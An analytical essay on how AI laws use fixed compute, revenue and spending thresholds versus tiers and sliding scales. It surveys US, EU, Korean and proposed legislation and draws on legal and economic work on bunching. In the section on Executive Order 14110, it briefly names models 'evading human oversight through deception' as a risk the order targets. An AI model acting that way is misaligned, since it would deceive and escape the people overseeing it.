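# Continuous Capability Measures and Binary Thresholds in AI Legislation

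## What a threshold does and what could replace it

Most laws written for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) use a numerical threshold to single out a small group of models or companies. Once the computation used to train a model, or in some laws the developer's annual revenue, passes a fixed value, the developer may have to publish a safety plan, test the model or report accidents. Legislatures use thresholds like this in nearly every field. But the properties of AI that worry people, such as what a system can do and how far it acts without human direction, vary by degree. A statute could therefore, at least in principle, make the duties vary by degree too.

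An AI law can tie duties to a measured quantity through a threshold, tiers or a sliding scale. A *threshold* is a fixed value, and the rule imposes a duty only on one side of it. A speed limit of 65 miles per hour works this way, since a driver breaks the law at 66 but not at 65. *Tiers* are several thresholds in a row, each adding duties. Speeding fines often rise in similar steps, with one amount for the first ten miles per hour over the limit and a larger one for the next ten. Under a *sliding scale*, the size of the duty changes continuously with the measured quantity, much as a flat percentage tax adds the same few cents to the bill for each extra dollar.

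The law professor Adam Kolber (2016), in *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law*, sets a flat fine of $100 for any speeding beside a fine of $10 for every mile per hour over the limit. With the limit at 65, a driver doing 66 owes $100 under the flat fine and $10 under the other. At 75 both fines come to $100. At 95 the flat fine is still $100, and the per-mile fine has reached $300. Writing x for the speed and L for the limit, the flat fine is 100 whenever x > L, the per-mile fine is 10 × (x − L) whenever x > L, and both are zero otherwise. Just past the limit the flat fine leaps from 0 to 100, while the per-mile fine starts close to nothing and grows. Such a leap, a jump in legal burden caused by a very small change in the measured quantity, is a *cliff*. The per-mile fine still has a line in it, since L appears in both formulas, but it has no cliff worth the name. (Strictly, it moves in $10 steps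 if the police count only whole miles per hour, and smaller steps would bring it closer to a true slope.)

Kolber calls a law "smooth" when a gradual change in the input gradually changes the legal outcome, as turning a dimmer switch gradually changes the light. A law is "bumpy" when a gradual change in the input sometimes has no effect and sometimes a dramatic one, as with an ordinary light switch.

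### The three parts of a threshold

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in 2024, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity of interest with a value and subjects those who exceed that value to more regulatory scrutiny. In the report's AI example, the quantity is training compute and the value is 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps a computer performs).

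Older laws also combine a quantity, a value and a consequence. Under the US Fair Labor Standards Act, the quantity is a business's annual gross revenue, the value is $500,000, and the consequence is a duty to keep certain records. The Federal Reserve supervises American banks more closely once their total consolidated assets reach $250 billion. The European Union's Digital Services Act places heavier obligations on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

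A drafter can change one part of a threshold without changing the others. Since June 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has recommended lowering the training-compute threshold for large developers from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). That proposal changes only the value, while others change the quantity being measured. Bommasani and colleagues sort the candidate quantities by what they describe: the developer (number of employees), the resources used to build the model (training compute), the model (test results) or its impact (number of users). They advise policymakers to start from the purpose of the law, so a rule meant to spare start-ups might be based on number of employees and a rule against misuse on dangerous abilities.

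Changing the consequence is a different kind of edit, and it is easy to confuse with changing the quantity.

### A graded measure can feed a yes-or-no rule

Training compute is already a continuous measure. One model might take 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and another 1.01 × 10²⁶, a difference of two percent. A rule with a threshold of 10²⁶ would apply to the second model's developer but not the first's. Replacing compute with a better measure would not, by itself, change this.

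A current proposal from industry has the same structure. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is another way of expressing *pretraining loss*, the model's average error on held-out text after its first stage of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, writes that Pachocki would have laboratories adopt "common limits" and commit not to cross each one until they reached a particular milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Loss falls in small steps as models improve, but the commitment is still binary because a developer either may go on or must wait. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply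 and disputed the choice of measure, setting out three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss.

Whether the consequence can be continuous too is the open question. Separating the measure from the duty gives four combinations:

| | Binary duty | Graded duty |
|---|---|---|
| **Graded measure** | Extra obligations for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP | A fine of $10 for each mile per hour over the limit |
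| **Categorical measure** | A licence for any chemical not on an official list | Incident reports that need more documentation for more serious classes of incident |

The compute rule comes from the EU's AI Act, under which a model above the threshold is presumed to carry "systemic risk". The chemical rule comes from the US Toxic Substances Control Act. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, the Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies make or have made in the United States. A substance is either on the list or "new", and nobody may manufacture a new one without a licence.

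Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the amount of supporting documentation in an incident report could depend on how severe the incident was. If an agency sorts incidents into, say, minor, serious and critical, the paperwork still grows with severity, but it can come in at most three amounts. Because a categorical measure can only produce steps, a sliding scale in the full sense needs both a graded measure and a duty that comes in amounts, as a fine does.

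A single legal instrument can combine thresholds with graded measures. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026), a proposal on the possible welfare of AI systems, uses thresholds to answer "When must we act?" and gradations to answer "How much should we care?" The per-mile speeding fine has the same structure, since only drivers who exceed the speed limit pay, and the fine increases with how far they exceed it.

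Grading a duty also differs from leaving it to someone's judgment. A ban on driving "at an unsafe speed" contains no number and gives police and courts plenty of discretion, but a driver still either breaks the law or does not. Kolber's per-mile fine leaves police and courts almost no discretion. This difference matters when reading news about AI policy. When Anthropic revised its own safety policy in early 2026, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the old version as a "binary trigger", a promise to stop training past a certain capability unless the company could be certain of safety, and the new one as a set of more flexible responses. That flexibility gives the company more discretion, whereas a sliding scale would fix in advance how much more a developer must do for each increase in the measured quantity.

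### What the measured quantity stands for

A language model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer runs text through the model, compares the model's prediction of the next piece of text with what actually follows, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. A machine that performs a billion billion operations per second would need a little over three years to reach 10²⁶, and about four months to reach 10²⁵.

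After this first stage, called pretraining, developers train the model further with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and teaches it skills such as writing code and solving science problems. The model then uses more computation, known as inference compute, each time it runs. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of compute thresholds, found that none of the rules it covered addresses inference compute.

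A *capability test* measures what the finished model can do. The most common form is a benchmark, a standard set of tasks or questions that produces a score. Other tests measure how much a model helps people. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one in which novices attempt a simulation of the core steps of a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without, to measure how much access raises their success rate. Researchers can also combine many results into one score, a *capability index*. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 153.99 on such an index, with an uncertainty interval from 151.54 to 158.38. If a statute set its threshold at 155, this score would not settle whether the model was above or below it, because the interval includes 155.

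A rule that scales with a model's capability score also requires more of the measure than a threshold does. With a threshold, a regulator needs to know only whether a model is above or below it. A scaled rule multiplies the score by something, and the result makes most sense if each extra point represents the same gain in capability anywhere on the scale. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units in the way that degrees Celsius do. A rise from 150 to 151 on an index may be a larger or smaller gain than a rise from 100 to 101, and nobody can currently tell which.

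Compute and capability are indirect measures of the harm that a safety law aims to prevent. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes training compute as a proxy for capabilities, and capabilities as a proxy for risk. The link between compute and capability rests on *scaling laws*, the observed pattern that models improve as developers train them with more computation and data. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) explicitly relies on scaling laws and calls the resulting thresholds "simple and clean, albeit imprecise". The link between capability and risk is closer to common sense, since a more capable model can do more damage, either in the wrong hands or through its own errors.

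Both steps, from compute to capability and from capability to risk, can fail. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that nearly every major AI regulation was based on the assumption that bigger pretraining runs were the main source of progress, and that recent events had undermined this assumption. Later evidence supports the warning. IT之家 reported that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Pretraining loss can also miss progress made after pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) used OpenAI's published figures to compare GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. He noted little difference in pretraining and concluded that OpenAI's progress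 between the two models came almost entirely from later stages of training. The step from capability to risk can fail because risk also depends on how a model is deployed. Two copies of one model have identical compute and test scores even if one stays in a laboratory and the other serves a hundred million people.

Governments accept the weak proxy largely because of timing. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but test results exist only once there is a model to test, and effects on the public only after release. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives this as the reason for regulating by compute. It argues that tying scrutiny to capabilities would be more direct, but that people often learn of them only after training or even deployment. Compute is also easier to measure. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*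 (2025) contrasts training compute, which can be measured reliably but may track risk poorly, with statistics on how people use a released model, which may track risk well but be hard to obtain.

### Certainty and sharp edges

Lawyers tend to value a threshold for its certainty. A company that cannot tell whether a law covers it may spend money on duties it does not owe, or neglect duties it does owe and face a penalty. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that this uncertainty also harms the public through weaker compliance, costlier enforcement and more lawsuits over scope. Clear lines also give people notice of what the law requires and limit officials' discretion. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, add that developers' compute totals usually differ by factors of ten, so most developers can tell which side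 of a line they are on without an exact count. They grant that there is something "inherently arbitrary" about a limit of 65 rather than 66, but observe that government sets such limits in every field.

Eisenberg's *Discontinuities in Criminal Law* names proportionality alongside predictability as a value of law, and an abrupt jump in legal duties is hard to reconcile with proportionality. Bommasani and colleagues raise a similar technical objection: "Most risks vary continuously, whereas thresholds set discrete boundaries". If two models differ by a few percent in compute and have nearly the same test scores, there is no technical reason for one to carry a full set of duties and the other none.

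Much of the technical criticism of compute thresholds, however, concerns the quantity measured or the value chosen rather than the jump in duties at the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who objects that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Better algorithms reach the same capability with less computation each year. Developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation, or adapt an existing model for typically less than one percent of its original pretraining compute. They can also get more out of a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each question. A sliding scale based on training compute would have all of these problems, because grading the duty addresses only the jump.

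## Where current AI laws draw their lines

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the figure of 10²⁶ operations into American policy in October 2023. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" in two ways. The first definition, based on capability, covered broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Such tasks included helping non-experts make biological weapons and evading human oversight through deception. Adding safeguards did not exempt a model. The second definition, which applied until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions, covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

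Companies above the placeholder value had to report to the government. A laboratory could tell from its own records whether it had exceeded that value, while the longer definition, as *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out, depended on subjective evaluations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but later American laws kept the same value.

### SB 1047 and the performance of a 2024 model

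California's SB 1047 started with the same number and added a second test meant to keep it from becoming outdated. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered a model if its training compute was above 10²⁶, or if that compute was "sufficiently large that it could reasonably be expected" to give performance similar to or better than that of a 10²⁶ model in 2024 on commonly used benchmarks.

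In the second case, the quantity is expected performance and the value is a level fixed in the past. Let P(C, t) be the performance expected from C operations with the methods of year t. The clause covers a model when P(C, t) is at least P(10²⁶, 2024). If better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of g each year, the compute threshold falls to 10²⁶ ÷ gⁿ operations n years after 2024, without any amendment by the legislature. For g = 3, the threshold is about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2026 and 1.2 × 10²⁴ in 2028.

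The clause would have been harder to apply. In May 2024 no publicly known model had been trained with 10²⁶ operations, so nobody could look up the scores that other models had to match. The clause also set no margin for how close a score had to be to count as "similar". Benchmarks in common use change, and once most new models score close to full marks on one, it can no longer separate them. The consequence was still binary, because a model that just matched the 2024 level would have brought its developer the full set of duties.

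Critics said the bill would stifle innovation, and the Assembly amended it repeatedly. The final version dropped the performance clause and required a covered model to have taken more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It also covered fine-tuned versions of covered models if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* highlights the change from "or" to "and". The May text could cover capable models that needed little compute, whereas the final text excluded models that became cheap to train once the price of compute had fallen. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

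The final bill contained one sliding scale, which set the maximum fines. Fines were capped at 10 percent of the cost of the compute used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for later ones. The maximum fine for a first violation was therefore $10 million for a developer that had spent $100 million on compute, and $100 million for one that had spent $1 billion.

### The laws now on the books

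The EU's AI Act uses a lower threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, as a presumption. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models, and presumes that a model has them once its training compute passes the threshold. The provider must then notify the Commission, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, whereas the executive order's placeholder covered every model above its threshold and no others.

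The European definition and the May 2024 clause both refer to other models' performance. SB 1047's reference point stays in 2024, so the clause covers more models every year. The EU's reference point moves with the frontier, so a model that led the field two years ago no longer matches the most advanced ones, although it is no safer than it was. A drafter worried about a particular level of danger would want the fixed reference, and one worried about the unknown abilities of the newest systems would want the moving one.

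When deciding whether to designate a model, the Commission considers the criteria in Annex XIII. These include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, training compute, the types of input and output, benchmark results (including the model's level of autonomy) and the number of users. Most of these are graded quantities, but only one has a numerical threshold. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users have access to it. The Annex gives no weights or formula for combining the criteria into a yes-or-no decision.

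The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 add two more thresholds. As a rule of thumb, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for example, the threshold for the modifier is 10²⁵ FLOP. This second threshold rises with the original model's training compute, but the duty still takes effect all at once when a modification exceeds it.

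Providers of systemic-risk models take on several duties at once. They must evaluate their models and test them against attacks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The maximum fine, however, varies continuously with turnover. The Act caps fines for these providers at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the cap stays at €15 million up to a turnover of €500 million and rises in proportion to turnover beyond that.

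Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, as the first enforceable framework in the United States for the most advanced AI systems. The law classifies developers first by training compute and then by revenue. A "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

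All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents. Large ones must also write, publish and follow a safety framework. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments narrowed the bill by excluding models below the compute threshold and limiting the framework requirement to large developers. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million. This cap is the same for every large developer, so it is about 0.17 percent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $600 million and 0.005 percent for one with revenue of $20 billion.

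The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 set a threshold that combined 10²⁶ operations with a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law, and the amended Act uses California's $500 million revenue threshold to identify large developers. Illinois has since enacted its own law, SB 315. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the state laws use revenue only to decide which developers are "large". AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

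South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, leaves its compute threshold to a presidential decree. The decree set it at 10²⁶ FLOP of cumulative training compute and added two conditions: the system must use the most advanced technology, and it must be capable of affecting people's lives, safety or basic rights broadly and seriously. The operator of a system that meets all three conditions must identify and reduce risks over the system's whole life and set up a way of handling accidents. The two added conditions can exclude systems that meet the compute threshold, whereas the European Commission can use its power of designation to include models that fall below the EU's threshold.

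### Federal and Californian proposals in December 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious frontier AI bills before Congress at the start of December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run an evaluation regime, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Trahan released a summary of a revised version on November 19, with the full text to follow, according to a press release on Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues call the revision the least prescriptive of the three bills because it contains no binding federal safety standards, and they note that Obernolte has not formally joined it.

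The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026) has an unusually detailed scope clause. Like SB 53, it starts with models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It then classifies their developers by revenue and AI spending. A developer is "large" if, over the preceding 36 months, it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It is "very large" if revenues passed $5 billion and spending reached $10 billion. These figures are recalculated on the first day of every month.

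Large developers would publish a safety framework and pay for an independent audit each year. Very large ones would also have to retain an independent verification organisation, a body licensed to judge whether their safeguards are adequate, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Each tier has both a spending test and a revenue test, and a developer must meet both. A company with enough revenue would therefore have to retain a verification organisation when its three-year spending rose from $9.99 billion to $10 billion. A laboratory that spent $20 billion but had almost no revenue would fall into neither tier.

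The same bill sets a graded standard without a number. The verifier checks for "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. A riskier model therefore needs more mitigation, but the verifier judges how much more, so a developer could not calculate the amount beforehand as it could a tax.

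Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19, and a discussion draft followed. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the outline as covering safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a dangerous model. Hashim and colleagues judge the bill the strongest of the three because government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before any deployment, including internal use. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

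One provision of the draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to development. If a model family scores 150 on some index in January and 156 in July, it has grown by a point a month, and a limit of 0.8 points a month would have stopped or delayed that growth. The measure is graded, but the duty is still binary, because a company either keeps to the limit or exceeds it. The measure also has the problem of unequal units that Lewis raised, since the same limit may be stricter at a score of 150 than at 100.

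Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3. It would require a licence before any advanced model is released. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, under which a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. A licence is a binary legal consequence because it is either granted or refused, although the agency that grants it could attach heavier or lighter conditions.

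California legislators proposed going further on December 7. In the blog post *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that one new bill, AB 1, would strengthen SB 53 and lower its compute threshold to 10²⁵, the value Anthropic has recommended for large developers. A second bill, SB 27, would limit the share of its computing that a company may use for AI research and development. It would also set minimum spending on safety and could lead to direct limits on how fast capability may increase.

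A proportional limit is a sliding scale. A company that controls C units of compute may use s × C for research, where s is the permitted share, so its allowance grows smoothly with C. But only frontier laboratories would face the limit, so the bill still needs a threshold to identify them. Mowshowitz supports the bill but reports that an OpenAI employee known as Roon worries about using fractional caps as one of the metrics.

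| Instrument | Quantity and value | Main consequence | Graded element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Training compute above 10²⁶; 10²³ for mainly biological data | Reports to the government | None |
| SB 1047, May 2024 (never law) | Compute above 10²⁶, or expected performance matching a 10²⁶ model of 2024 | Full set of safety duties | Performance, as a measure only |
| SB 1047, final (vetoed) | Compute above 10²⁶ and cost above $100 million | Full set of safety duties | Penalty cap of 10% or 30% of compute cost |
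| EU AI Act | Presumption above 10²⁵; designation under Annex XIII | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Fine cap tied to turnover; modifier's line at one third of original compute |
| SB 53 (California) | Compute above 10²⁶; then revenue above $500 million | Transparency and incident reports; then a safety framework | Penalty by severity, up to $1 million |
| AI Basic Act (South Korea) | Compute of 10²⁶, plus advanced technology and serious potential effects | Lifetime risk management | None in the compute rule |
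| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 (proposed) | Compute above 10²⁶; then two tiers of revenue and spending | Framework and audit; then ongoing verification | Mitigation weighed against risk, by judgment |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Rate of capability growth or development inputs; agency sets the value | Staying within the bound | Rate, as a measure only |
| SB 27 (California, proposed) | Share of compute spent on AI research | A cap on that research | Allowance proportional to total compute |

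None of the enacted laws scales a safety duty continuously with any quantity. Any continuous scaling in these laws applies only to fines.

### How the compute lines have aged

Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Under SB 53, a model below that figure is not a frontier model, however capable it is. A developer with even one larger model is still a frontier developer and must keep a safety framework for its larger models. But the duty to publish a transparency report applies to the release of a new frontier model. The law could therefore require a report for a larger model but not for a smaller, more capable one, even if the smaller one led the field. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway, so the public loses little in its case, but the law would not compel another company to do the same.

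The May 2024 text of SB 1047 would very probably have covered those Claude models, because a model that advanced the frontier in 2026 surely performs at least as well as a model trained with 10²⁶ operations could have in 2024. The EU's presumption covers any of them trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission could designate the rest.

A threshold can also become too broad. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was among the first models that outside researchers estimated to be above 10²⁵ FLOP. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30. A category meant for the most advanced models had filled up with models that were merely large, some of them well behind the frontier. The EU's threshold has drifted towards covering too many models and California's towards covering too few, and moving either one reduces one error but increases the other. AB 1 would accept that trade-off.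 At 2024 prices, a 10²⁶ FLOP training run cost more than $100 million, so a run a tenth of the size would have cost more than $10 million, which many more companies could afford. SB 53's revenue test would still spare most of them the heavier duties.

Raising or lowering a compute threshold does not account for capability that a model gains when it runs. SB 53 and the July FRONTIER text count the original training run, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the Commission's guidelines also count the computation used to generate synthetic training data. All of this happens before release. Extra inference compute after release, whether for longer reasoning or for a hundred copies that divide up a task, does not change the total that the law measures. A law that also counted inference compute would give one model thousands of different totals, because the amount depends on the user and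 the task, and nobody could know those totals on the day of release.

### A first filter, or a whole company

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that training compute works best as an initial filter for models that deserve closer scrutiny, because it is available early and outsiders can check it. The paper concludes that compute should not by itself determine what precautions a developer must take. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo et al., 2025) likewise treats the threshold as a trigger for further evaluation.

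Heim and Koessler's argument is a good defence of the European rule, under which a provider can contest the presumption and the Commission can consider other criteria. It is a weaker defence of SB 53, which has no second stage, so the threshold alone determines whether the duties apply. A first filter should also err on the side of catching too much, because a needless test costs some money, while a missed model may never be tested. The American threshold of 10²⁶ operations now misses models that advanced the frontier, which is the error a first filter most needs to avoid. In 2026, Heim and Koessler's argument therefore supports a lower threshold with lighter initial requirements.

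Sara Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, doubts that any fixed compute threshold will work. For example, Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion parameters, was outperformed a year later by the far smaller Llama 3 8B. She recommends thresholds that move, for instance by covering a top percentile of each year's models, together with an index that combines compute with other indicators of risk. A percentile keeps the threshold current, but it always covers the same share of models, even if all of that year's models are harmless or all are dangerous.

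In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating the company instead, with duties for any developer whose spending on AI research passes some large figure, such as $1 billion a year. The rules would cover what the company does as a whole, including how it guards its models from theft and how it uses them internally before release. A new training method would not change which companies are covered, since a company that moves its budget from pretraining to reinforcement learning still spends the same amount. A draft statute by Ball takes a similar approach and defines "frontier AI research and development" as an activity in its own right.

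Companies already report revenue and research spending in their annual accounts, which are usually audited. Both are measured in units of equal size, which makes them far easier to use in a formula than benchmark scores. The American laws and bills have so far used them only to sort developers into tiers after a compute test. The July FRONTIER text, for example, would not cover a company that spent $10 billion but trained no model above 10²⁶ operations.

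Spending, like compute, is an input and can mislead. A small company that distils a powerful model may produce something dangerous on a modest budget, and company-based scope would miss it. The same scope could cover a retailer that spends billions on product recommendation software, which poses little danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach suits risks that come from how the biggest developers behave, but it gives a regulator little help in telling which of a company's models needs the most care.

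## Choosing between a line, steps and a slope

After choosing whether a law should measure compute, revenue or spending, a drafter must decide whether the duty applies all at once, in steps or gradually as that measure rises. Kolber argued for gradual change in a 2014 article, *Smooth and Bumpy Laws*, and later applied the argument to criminal law.

### Near-identical cases

Retributivists think punishment should match the seriousness of the offence, while consequentialists want whatever punishment has the best results, mainly by deterring crime and confining dangerous people. On either view, a slightly worse offence or a slightly more dangerous offender generally calls for slightly more punishment. Seriousness and danger vary by degree, and so can fines and prison terms. If the punishment jumps at some point, the law treats two people on opposite sides of the jump very differently although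 they did almost the same thing, and it treats people on the same side alike even when their conduct differed a lot. Kolber calls the gap between the right sentence and the nearest one available "rounding error", and in criminal law that error can amount to years in prison.

Arkansas, for example, can add ten years to the sentence of someone who sells drugs within 1,000 feet of a school. The law treats a sale 100 feet away the same as one 900 feet away, and adds nothing at 1,001 feet. Kolber answers the usual defence, that the law has to draw a line somewhere, by arguing that so much need not depend on which side of the line a sale falls. A legislature could instead add one day in prison for each foot inside the zone. The addition would be nearly three years right beside the school and next to nothing at the edge, so the 1,000-foot line would remain but crossing it would change the sentence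 very little.

Kolber (2021) points out in *Line Drawing in the Dark* that a gradual rule also limits the damage from putting the line in the wrong place. If the zone should have ended at 900 feet, a seller at 950 feet would serve 50 days too many under the day-per-foot rule and up to ten years too many under the existing rule. This may be the part of the argument most useful for AI law, because nobody can show that 10²⁶ operations is a better threshold than half or twice that.

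The argument depends on harm rising gradually, and harm may not do so even when the measured quantity does. It also does not show which quantity to measure, so it does not justify scaling legal duties with a quantity that predicts danger poorly.

### What a line saves

Kolber accepts that smooth laws often cost more to apply. Under the Arkansas rule, a court only needs to know whether the sale happened inside the zone. Under the day-per-foot rule, it also needs to know the distance, and the lawyers have a reason to argue over every foot.

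Some jumps are also hard to remove. The first night in prison changes a person's life far more than the thousandth. Similarly, a company has to find an auditor and set up records for its first outside audit, while a longer audit the following year may add only some fees. Even a smooth law needs a minimum below which no one is prosecuted, because very small wrongs do not justify the cost of a prosecution.

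Another argument for lines is that they give clearer notice and restrain officials. Kolber compares a judge who may impose any sentence from zero to twenty years with one who must stay between five and fifteen. The average sentence could be the same, but people can better predict their sentence under the narrower range, which may also leave less room for bias. However, the problem in this example comes from the judge's discretion, which a fixed formula such as the day-per-foot rule removes.

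The legal economist Louis Kaplow analysed these costs more generally in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). He calls a law a rule if its content is fixed before people act, and a standard if a court or agency supplies the content afterwards. "No faster than 65" is a rule and "no unsafe driving" is a standard. A rule usually costs more to create, because someone has to work out the right speed in advance. A standard costs more each time it applies, because drivers have to guess what a court would consider unsafe, and the court then has to decide. If the rule costs F more to write and saves s on each of n uses, it is cheaper once n × s is greater than F. A rule therefore suits driving, which happens billions of times, while a standard suits conduct that is rare and varied.

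*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) explains that how finely a law distinguishes between cases is separate from whether its details are set before or after people act. An income tax schedule distinguishes between incomes a dollar apart, and taxpayers can read it before they earn anything. A sliding scale can therefore be just as precise a rule as a line, because a company that knows its score and the formula can calculate its duty in advance.

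A scale costs more to apply because every developer above the minimum needs an accurate measurement, not only those close to a line. Kaplow's reasoning extends to this choice. If there are n cases, and in each one the finer measurement costs m and a better-fitting duty is worth b, the scale is worth having when n × (b − m) exceeds the added cost of designing it.

Outsiders can also check a threshold more easily than a sliding scale. A researcher who can estimate training compute only to within a factor of two can still tell that a model trained with about 10²⁷ operations is above 10²⁶. If the duty were proportional to compute, the same researcher could not tell whether a company had done everything required or only half of it.

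A legislature can keep a line but let some models be exempted from it. Arnold and Bernardo suggest a process for this, for instance for a model that has been in use for months without materially contributing to the risk in question. Exemptions help in individual cases, but they can bring back the official judgment that the line was supposed to avoid. In tax law, where lawyers have debated the choice at length, *Sharp Lines and Sliding Scales in Tax Law* (Fox and Goldin, 2020) concludes that sliding scales are frequently feasible and can often serve policy better than sharp lines. Tax is well suited to sliding scales, however, because the authorities already measure income to the dollar and the taxpayer owes money, which can be charged in any amount.

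### How firms behave near a line

A cliff also gives people a reason to stay on its favourable side. When many do, the result is *bunching*, an excess of firms or products just on that side of the threshold.

The best-known study of bunching among firms comes from France, where many duties begin at 50 employees. A firm of that size must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with staff, and send the government monthly details of its employment contracts. Collective dismissals also become more expensive. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used French tax records from 1995 to 2007, focusing on about 200,000 manufacturers.

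Their method relies on the fact that, in most countries, the number of firms falls steadily with size, in a pattern that looks like a straight line on logarithmic axes. In the French tax data, the line breaks, with an excess of firms at 49 employees and a shortage from 50 to about 59, and then resumes at the same angle but lower down. The excess and the shortage show that some firms stay small to avoid the duties. The lower line implies that firms above the threshold employ fewer people than they otherwise would, as if the state taxed them on each worker. Garicano and colleagues put the equivalent tax at 2.3 percent of wages. They also found that 12 percent of firms with 49 employees had 49 again the next year, compared with 4 percent of firms at 47 and 2 percent at 52.

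The net jump in cost at the fiftieth worker was fairly small, about 0.21 of one worker's annual pay. The 2.3 percent charge on 50 wages comes to 1.15 times one worker's annual pay, but the model also produced a negative fixed cost of 0.94 of a year's pay, which offsets most of the charge. The fixed cost may be negative because firms that had to collect all this information then ran themselves a little better.

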